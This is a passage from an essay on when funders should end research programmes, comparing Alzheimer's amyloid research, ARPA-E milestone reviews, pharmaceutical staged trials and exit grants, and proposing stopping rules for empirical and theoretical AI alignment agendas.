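The persistence claim seemed strongest after 2012, when large trials of two amyloid drugs, bapineuzumab and solanezumab, failed. Companies and public funders carried on, with some reason. Neither drug removed much of the amyloid already in the brain, and scans suggested that some participants had no build-up to remove. The trials showed that those drugs did not work in those patients, but not whether a stronger drug could help. This excuse for continuing was at least partly right, although supporters of a failing programme can nearly always find one like it.

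In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, patients on a later drug, lecanemab, worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points on a placebo. They declined 27% more slowly, a delay of about five months over the trial. About 13% of patients on the drug had brain swelling, mostly without symptoms, compared with 2% on the placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration fully approved lecanemab in July 2023. A year later it approved a second amyloid drug, donanemab, which slowed decline by a similar amount but caused swelling more often.

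A funder who had stopped all amyloid research in 2012 would probably have prevented or delayed the first drugs shown to slow the disease. That is a real drawback of strict stopping rules, even if many patients and doctors would barely notice a difference of 0.45 points. But the success falls far short of what people had hoped for after three decades of amyloid's dominance, and it doesn't show that amyloid deserved as large a share as it received. No treatment based on a rival explanation had done as well by then. The rivals may have been wrong, or they may have received too little money to succeed, so the value claim remains open.

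Alignment research is younger than Alzheimer's research, but funding in both fields is growing fast, and private companies pay for much of the work. Alignment's dominant methods have also changed more quickly. Interpretability researchers turned away from sparse autoencoders within about two years of their becoming popular, whereas amyloid remained the main drug target through two decades of disappointing results. The largest difference is in feedback, because alignment has no equivalent of lecanemab's placebo-controlled trial.

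## Ways of ending projects and how well they work

An inexpensive early test can sometimes show whether an expensive project is worth running. Take the earlier project that needs $2 million for a 10% chance of a result worth $15 million. Funding it outright loses $0.5 million in expectation. Now suppose a test costing $0.2 million reveals in advance whether the project will work. The funder then pays the $2 million only in the 10% of cases where it will, so the expected gain is

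0.10 × ($15 million − $2 million) − $0.2 million = $1.1 million.

Real tests sometimes give the wrong result. The table is based on the assumptions that the test is equally reliable for projects that would work and projects that wouldn't, and that the funder always acts on the result.

| How often the test is right | Chance that a project passes | Chance that a project which passes will work | Expected gain ($ million) |
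|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 26% | 31% | 0.48 |
| 70% | 34% | 21% | 0.17 |
| 60% | 42% | 14% | −0.14 |

Below a reliability of about 65%, the funder does better to skip both the test and the project.

Funding a project that fails wastes $2 million, but stopping one that would have worked forfeits $13 million. The more valuable the possible result, the more the second mistake matters. If the result were worth $100 million, funding the project outright would gain $8 million, and a test that was right 80% of the time would be worthless. A project that failed the test would still have a 2.7% chance of success, worth $2.7 million, so the funder should pay the $2 million anyway. Many alignment researchers think solving their problem would be worth far more than $100 million, in which case only a very accurate test should end an agenda.

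### Fixed terms and rotating managers

DARPA, the US military's research agency, hires programme managers from universities and industry for a few years at a time. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues describe the model DARPA pioneered, in which these managers design a programme, select its projects and actively manage them. When a manager's term ends, someone else takes over the projects still running. In theory, the new manager will find it easier to close a failing project because they did not choose it.

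The best data come from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA. Its programme directors serve three years and can extend once for another three, according to Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks*. They spend the first 12 to 18 months managing projects they inherited and planning their own. Since projects usually last two or three years, most are still running when the director who chose them leaves.

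The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* reports that 70% of the projects it examined changed director at least once. Changing director made a project no more likely to end early or miss its milestones, after adjustments for its size, planned length and the kind of organisation running it. Projects that changed director were somewhat more likely to lead to a patent application.

Rotation therefore did no visible harm, but it didn't lead to more closures either. If directors had been protecting their own failing projects, their successors should have ended more of them. Perhaps the directors weren't doing this, or perhaps their successors came to like the projects they inherited. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' findings on inherited projects make the second explanation plausible.

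Fixed terms for managers also don't limit how long the research lasts. DARPA's offices often support work on one strategic problem for decades while the people in charge change. In AI safety, ARIA follows the same general model, but its largest change of plan didn't depend on a new director, since Dalrymple cancelled his own competition.

### Milestones at ARPA-E

The average ARPA-E award is $2.3 million. Before a project begins, the team and the programme director agree on technical milestones. Every quarter the team reports its progress and the director rates the project green, yellow or red. Yellow means the project has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a critical milestone and may not recover. The director can then extend the project, cut it, rewrite the milestones or recommend ending it.

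The Department of Energy (2025) credits strict milestones with letting ARPA-E move money rapidly to the most promising technologies, but the agency's early record looks more lenient. Of the 440 projects in the National Academies analysis, 25 ended early, or about 6%. The same chapter elsewhere counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11%. On average, directors added $0.2 million and half a year to a project, and at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. If both sides can rewrite a milestone, it can prompt them to discuss the project but doesn't oblige them to end it.

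A good argument for this leniency is that 34% of projects rated red in one quarter improved to yellow or green in the next. If the same proportion improve after two red quarters in a row, about a third of the projects that an automatic rule ended at that point would otherwise have improved the next quarter. A director can instead find out whether the idea has failed or the lead scientist has been ill.

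Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, studied ARPA-E's internal records and found that directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong, so they seem to use this power mainly to limit losses. Projects whose budgets or timelines they cut were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects that ended up about the same size. That suggests directors were cutting the weaker projects, although the cuts themselves may also have hurt those projects.

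Goldstein and Kearney think this kind of management can make public research more productive if the funder also takes large risks at the start. ARPA-E takes such risks. Almost half of its projects would not have been funded if it had simply chosen the proposals with the highest average review scores, and among proposals with the same average, its directors tended to prefer those that reviewers disagreed about. A funder that can stop after a year has less to lose from trying an unpopular idea. Stopping rules could therefore help small agendas get their first grant, even if the money from closed programmes never reaches them.

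By a later count in E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*, ARPA-E has given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects. These led to at least 173 companies, which have raised another $15.2 billion from private investors. These totals don't show how much ARPA-E's quarterly reviews helped, because there is no equivalent agency without them for comparison.

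### Staged review of new drugs

Drug companies stop far more of the projects they start. A Phase I trial tests a drug's safety in a few dozen people, Phase II looks for signs that it works in up to a few hundred, and Phase III may need thousands. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, cite average costs at large companies of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million for the three phases. Each phase is in effect a test that a company pays for before deciding whether to fund the next.

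AstraZeneca used these tests badly. Between 2005 and 2010, only 15% of its drugs succeeded in Phase II, against an industry average of 29%, according to BioPharma Dive. In 2011 the company began basing its decisions on five questions: whether a drug had the right biological target, reached the right tissue, was safe enough, suited an identifiable group of patients and could sell. It also encouraged staff to look for the truth about a drug instead of defending it. The share of its drug candidates that successfully completed Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

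Better stopping decisions don't fully explain AstraZeneca's improved results. *Six decades of evidence*, part of a published exchange about why drugs fail, notes that the company also changed how it chose targets and patients, predicted doses and tested safety. Failure rates were also falling elsewhere. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 50,000 drug projects and found that those entering a phase in 2010–2013 failed less often than those from the previous decade, although the improvement in Phase III could be due to chance. AstraZeneca's results also mostly concern well-understood targets, and BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) calls novel biology the more telling test.

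A higher success rate also doesn't necessarily mean more successes. Suppose 4 of 100 drug candidates would succeed. If a company drops 79 of the others before it starts counting, its success rate rises from 4% to 19%, but it still gets four drugs. It has saved a lot of money, but someone who saw only the two percentages might think it had become almost five times better at inventing drugs.

Eli Lilly gave the early decisions about its drugs to a separate unit called Chorus. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) describes how it worked. Chorus staff first listed what would have to be true for a drug to succeed, for example that it reached its target in the body. They then designed the smallest experiments that could settle those points, changed the plan weekly or even daily as results arrived, and recommended continuing or stopping. Chorus had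 only 24 staff and paid outside companies to do most of the laboratory and clinical work. The staff did not follow drugs into the later stages, so their next jobs did not depend on favourable results.

One of Chorus's first cases was a treatment for psychosis. Three years into development, brain scans showed that hardly any of the drug reached the central nervous system. The team argued that tiny amounts might be enough and kept going. After five years Lilly handed the drug to Chorus, which showed within seven months that it had no benefit. By the end of 2007 Chorus had finished with seven drugs and recommended stopping three. In some cases it worked almost twice as fast as Lilly's usual process, at less than a third of the cost. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) reports that Chorus was still substantially faster and cheaper after ten years.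 But Lilly didn't assign drugs to Chorus at random, so some of the difference may come from which drugs it received.

Formal reviews achieve little if the people presenting the evidence want the project to continue. A chemicals company described in the Harvard Business Review article introduced staged decisions, rigorous progress reviews and strict deadlines, but its failure rate didn't improve because skilful project champions always found the numbers they needed to pass. The company did better once it recruited different kinds of people for the early and late stages.

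Separate early testing is worthwhile only when it is much cheaper than what follows. By the article's rule of thumb, the early stage should cost between a fiftieth and a fifth as much per project as the late one. The $0.2 million test of a $2 million project falls within that range. For the $30,000 grants that grantmaking.ai makes, the test would have to cost between $600 and $6,000, which might buy a day or two of an expert's time.

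Public funders can also use staged review. The US National Institutes of Health runs a network that develops drugs for brain diseases. According to *National Institutes of Health Blueprint Neurotherapeutics Network*, the network planned from the outset to lose half its projects at every stage. It launched 15 projects between 2011 and 2013 and formally reviewed each one once or twice a year to decide whether to continue it. If half stopped at each of three stages, about two would remain. Announcing a failure rate in advance may make closure less humiliating, because most teams will go through it.

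### Companies with only one drug

Lilly could stop developing its psychosis drug and still have plenty of other work, but a company with one drug would have to close or start again. To see what difference this makes, Guedj and Scharfstein compared mature and early-stage companies, using 235 cancer drugs that public companies began testing between 1990 and 2002. The early-stage companies had revenues of no more than $30 million and typically only one or two drugs in development.

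| | Mature companies | Early-stage companies with under $30 million in cash | Early-stage companies with more cash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 50.9% | 75.6% |
| Then moved to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 25.0% | 3.2% |

Early-stage companies continued developing drugs after Phase I more often than mature companies did, and their drugs did worse. Tumours shrank in about 6% of patients in their Phase II trials, compared with 12% in mature companies' trials. Cash-rich early-stage companies did worst. They took 31 drugs into Phase II within two years, and only one reached Phase III in the next three years.

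Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that the next trial succeeds, *X* the value of success, *I* the cost of the trial and *A* what the drug would be worth if the company stopped. Shareholders want to continue only when

*pX* − *I* ≥ *A*.

Managers also value keeping their jobs and their expertise, which adds a private benefit, *b*:

*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*.

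In the $2 million example, *pX* − *I* is −$0.5 million. If the project is worth nothing once stopped, shareholders would stop it, but managers with a *b* of $0.7 million would continue. *b* can also represent excessive optimism, so the managers need not be acting cynically.

Guedj and Scharfstein also checked whether small companies might have been right to continue because they were taking bigger gambles. The gap remained after they allowed for how novel each drug was and how large its market would be. The small companies' drugs that reached the market also sold less, although there were only seven. The study can't separate the effect of having one product from the effects of other differences between young and established companies. Pammolli and colleagues found that biotechnology companies had since become as productive as large pharmaceutical ones. That may mean the problem has faded,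 but many biotechnology companies have several drugs.

An organisation built around one alignment agenda, such as ARC, is in a similar position, so its researchers' *b* is probably large. The results for cash-rich companies suggest that a big, unconditional grant to such a group could make this worse. But the poorer drug companies had to persuade investors, who could look at Phase I results. A funder of mathematical theory has no evidence that clear, so keeping theorists short of money might end good agendas as well as bad ones.

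Reducing *b* may be better than reducing the grant. A funder could promise a single-agenda group two more years of support for the same people if they conclude that their agenda has failed. MIRI's general donations gave it something like this freedom. Groups with several agendas already have this freedom, although the psychosis drug at Lilly shows that it isn't always enough. Guedj and Scharfstein also see an advantage in single-product companies, because founders who keep control of an idea have a stronger incentive to make discoveries with it. A funder that insisted on diversified institutes might lose the people most determined to make an unusual agenda work.

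### Paying people to stop

X, the part of Alphabet that develops speculative technology, tries to offset *b* with rewards. Its head, Astro Teller, said in a 2016 talk that teams which end their own projects receive applause, promotions and bonuses. That year a team that had been turning seawater into fuel closed its project because the fuel would have cost too much. But Loon, which began at X as a plan to provide internet access from balloons, lasted about nine years before Alphabet closed it in 2021. Nobody can say how long either project would have lasted without the rewards.

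The Harvard Business Review article also describes a semiconductor manufacturer that realised its pay system discouraged people from ending doubtful projects early. The company began to reward quick failures that were based on evidence, and its product development became more productive. The article includes no figure for the improvement, and because this is only one company, the improvement could have had other causes.

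In the model, a payment for stopping, *e*, adds to *A*. Managers with a *b* of $0.7 million and a project worth −$0.5 million will stop if *e* is more than $0.2 million. Paying them $0.3 million lets the funder avoid losing $0.5 million. But if the payment is too generous, people will close good projects or start hopeless ones to collect it. A payment of $1 million would persuade the same managers to abandon a project with an expected gain of $0.2 million.

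Exit grants do something similar for organisations. A foundation that has decided to leave makes one last grant, large enough to give the recipient time to find other donors or close in an orderly way. When Open Philanthropy stopped running its criminal justice programme in 2021, it gave about $50 million to Just Impact, a new organisation led by the programme's former staff. Exit grants may make funders more willing to leave, because leaving no longer means dismissing people at short notice. Testing this would require comparing how quickly funders leave with and without exit grants, and Just Impact is only one example.

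The need is clearest for researchers with few possible employers, such as the agent foundations team that left MIRI. Six months' pay at $250,000 a year would cost $125,000 per person, much less than training somebody new in agent foundations two years later, when Resolution revived the work.

### Ending the wrong project

Messenger RNA carries instructions that cells use to make proteins. In the early 1990s Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to use it as a medicine, but funders repeatedly rejected her applications and the university demoted her in 1995. Scepticism was reasonable, because injected mRNA broke down quickly and caused inflammation. Karikó carried on with a colleague, Drew Weissman, who had funding. In 2005 they showed that a small chemical change to the mRNA prevented much of the inflammation. The main mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 used this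 discovery, and the two shared a Nobel Prize in 2023.

Funders should still end some projects. Karikó's case is well known because she succeeded, and hardly anyone remembers the researchers who persisted for 20 years and found nothing. Her reviewers may have made a sensible decision with the evidence they had. But her case shows how people can correctly identify an obstacle and then wrongly dismiss the whole idea because of it. It also shows the value of a second source of support, since the work survived only because somebody else could pay for it.

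Lilly tested a drug it had dropped and found that it may have ended the project too soon. It had abandoned the drug, a treatment for neurological disorders, before any clinical trial because similar molecules affected people's vision. Chorus ran several small trials, found no visual problems and saw signs that the drug worked. By 2008 the drug was in late Phase II. It could still have failed, but the original reason for dropping it had been wrong. Companies rarely find out whether they were wrong to drop a drug, so their records contain many more examples of projects that lasted too long than of projects that ended too soon.

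Novel research is especially vulnerable to cancellation. Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire successful later drugs. However, companies can evaluate incremental candidates more easily because the science behind them is better established. Reviewers who count only a project's own results will therefore undervalue novel work, which is also harder for them to judge.

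Officials can also use the power to end projects for reasons unrelated to research. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Termination of 223 Projects, Saving Over $7.5 Billion* reports that the Trump administration ended 321 awards, including some from ARPA-E, and says that the previous administration had rushed many awards through without adequate documentation. The Federation of American Scientists' *When Ambition Meets Reality* argues that standard contract clauses letting the government end an award "for convenience" had created "an easy kill switch". Officials could have left the clauses out but kept them because that seemed safer. Independent reviewers offer little protection if the same administration controls their jobs. The department's office for large demonstration projects had used independent assessments to reduce bias, but it lost all its assessment staff in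 the first half of 2025, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

Alignment agendas with no agreed measure of progress are exposed to both dangers. Doctors can measure whether a tumour has shrunk, but theorists and their critics disagree about whether a theorem about idealised agents is progress, so whether an agenda passes a test depends on which side wrote it. Numerical measures don't always help either, as the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders showed. A reviewer's general impression of a theoretical agenda may be right no more than 60% or 70% of the time. By the earlier calculation, an impression of that accuracy is worth little when the possible result is small, and nothing when it is very large.

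### What AI safety funders do now

Most of the stopping conditions AI safety funders have published concern time, money or staffing. Coefficient Giving's grant to Epoch AI has a fixed term, and part of its grant to Resolution depends on hiring and computing needs. These conditions limit how much a programme can spend but don't specify a research result that would end it. Grant agreements may contain unpublished research milestones.

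An end date is still a kind of stopping rule, and probably the right one for a $30,000 grant, where closer supervision would cost too much. But the same grantmaker often decides whether to renew, with no agreed standard and with a good reason to avoid putting friends out of work.

ARIA has the strongest powers to intervene, as its cancelled competition showed. AI companies can also end a project at any time, but they seldom say in advance what would make them do so. Google DeepMind's team set a better example with sparse autoencoders, although no funder required it to. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets conditions for holding back a model but none for deciding when a line of safety research has failed.

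Supervision like ARPA-E's would also need more staff. A director there might handle about 20 projects. A new AI safety grantmaker might direct $30 million in a year, which would pay for 13 projects at the average award of $2.3 million, few enough for one director. Split into grants of $30,000, the same money would fund 1,000 projects and require 4,000 quarterly reviews a year. Funders could therefore reserve milestones for their larger grants, where another year of funding a failing project also costs the most.

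### A rule for an agenda with measurable results

Suppose an interpretability team of six asks for $4 million over three years to develop methods for finding hidden flaws in AI models. The funder and the team could sign these terms before the work starts:

1. The funder pays $2 million for the first 18 months.
2. An outside group then trains 40 models, each with a different hidden flaw. The team tries to describe every flaw. So does a comparison group with the same amount of time, which may use only simple methods such as linear probes, questioning the model and searching its training data.
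3. If the team finds at least six more flaws than the comparison group, the funder pays the other $2 million. If not, the grant ends. Neither side may change the threshold, but the team can apply again as a new applicant.
4. If the grant ends, all six people receive six months' pay. They can use the time to look for work, plan a new agenda or publish what failed.
5. The rest of the money goes to small projects that reviewers have endorsed but nobody has funded.

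The test is more reliable with more models. Suppose the team's methods really find 70% of flaws and the simple methods find 40%. If the results for each model are independent, the team has about a 94% chance of passing, compared with about 10% if its methods are no better than the simple ones. With only 10 models and a threshold of two extra flaws, those chances would be about 76% and 25%. In the table of test reliability, the larger test corresponds to a gain of roughly $0.8 million and the smaller one to roughly $0.3 million.

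Six months' pay for six people at $250,000 a year each comes to $0.75 million, which leaves $1.25 million, enough for about 40 projects at grantmaking.ai's average. The fifth term is needed because closing a programme doesn't otherwise move money to neglected work. Under the second term, an outside group runs the test and the team can't choose which results to present. This guards against champions like those who got through every review at the chemicals company.

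### A rule for a theoretical agenda

The same test would be useless for three mathematicians studying how an AI system could trust its successor. An early deadline could also drive them towards safer problems, since the evidence from biology favours long funding that tolerates failure. Their terms might be:

1. The funder pays all three for five years, at a cost of $3.75 million, and doesn't judge their results in the first four.
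2. Within six months they publish the questions their agenda has to answer, and say what discovery would persuade them to give it up.
3. At the end of the fourth year, three people review the work. The researchers choose one, the funder chooses another, and both sides agree on a mathematician or computer scientist from outside AI safety. Each reviewer decides whether the team has settled one of its questions, shown why it was the wrong question, or made a prediction that somebody could test on a real model.
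4. One favourable reviewer is enough for a three-year renewal. A second renewal needs two.
5. If the discovery that the researchers named has occurred, the agenda ends whatever the reviewers think.
6. If the agenda ends, the researchers still receive their fifth year's pay and can work on whatever they like.

The fifth term borrows the idea of a hard stop from *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery*, which proposes a scoring system for drug programmes. Under that system, a programme can score zero on one critical test and full marks on the other four, and still reach 75 points out of 100, the threshold for advancing. A separate rule stops it anyway, so that high scores on the other tests can't make up for a fatal weakness.

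The fourth term is meant to favour persistence. Suppose each reviewer, judging independently, is right only 60% of the time. A promising agenda would then have a 94% chance of its first renewal, and a hopeless one would have a 78% chance. The promising agenda would have about a 61% chance of getting both renewals, and the hopeless one about 28%. The funder would waste money on some hopeless agendas for years, but three salaries cost little compared with a large programme, and losing a good idea could be much worse than wasting that money.

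A funder using either rule would still not know how often it had stopped the wrong agenda. Several funders could find out together by randomly choosing a few of the agendas they had ended and funding each for two more years. Most of these agendas would probably achieve nothing, but if even one in five produced something that other researchers used, the rules would be too strict.
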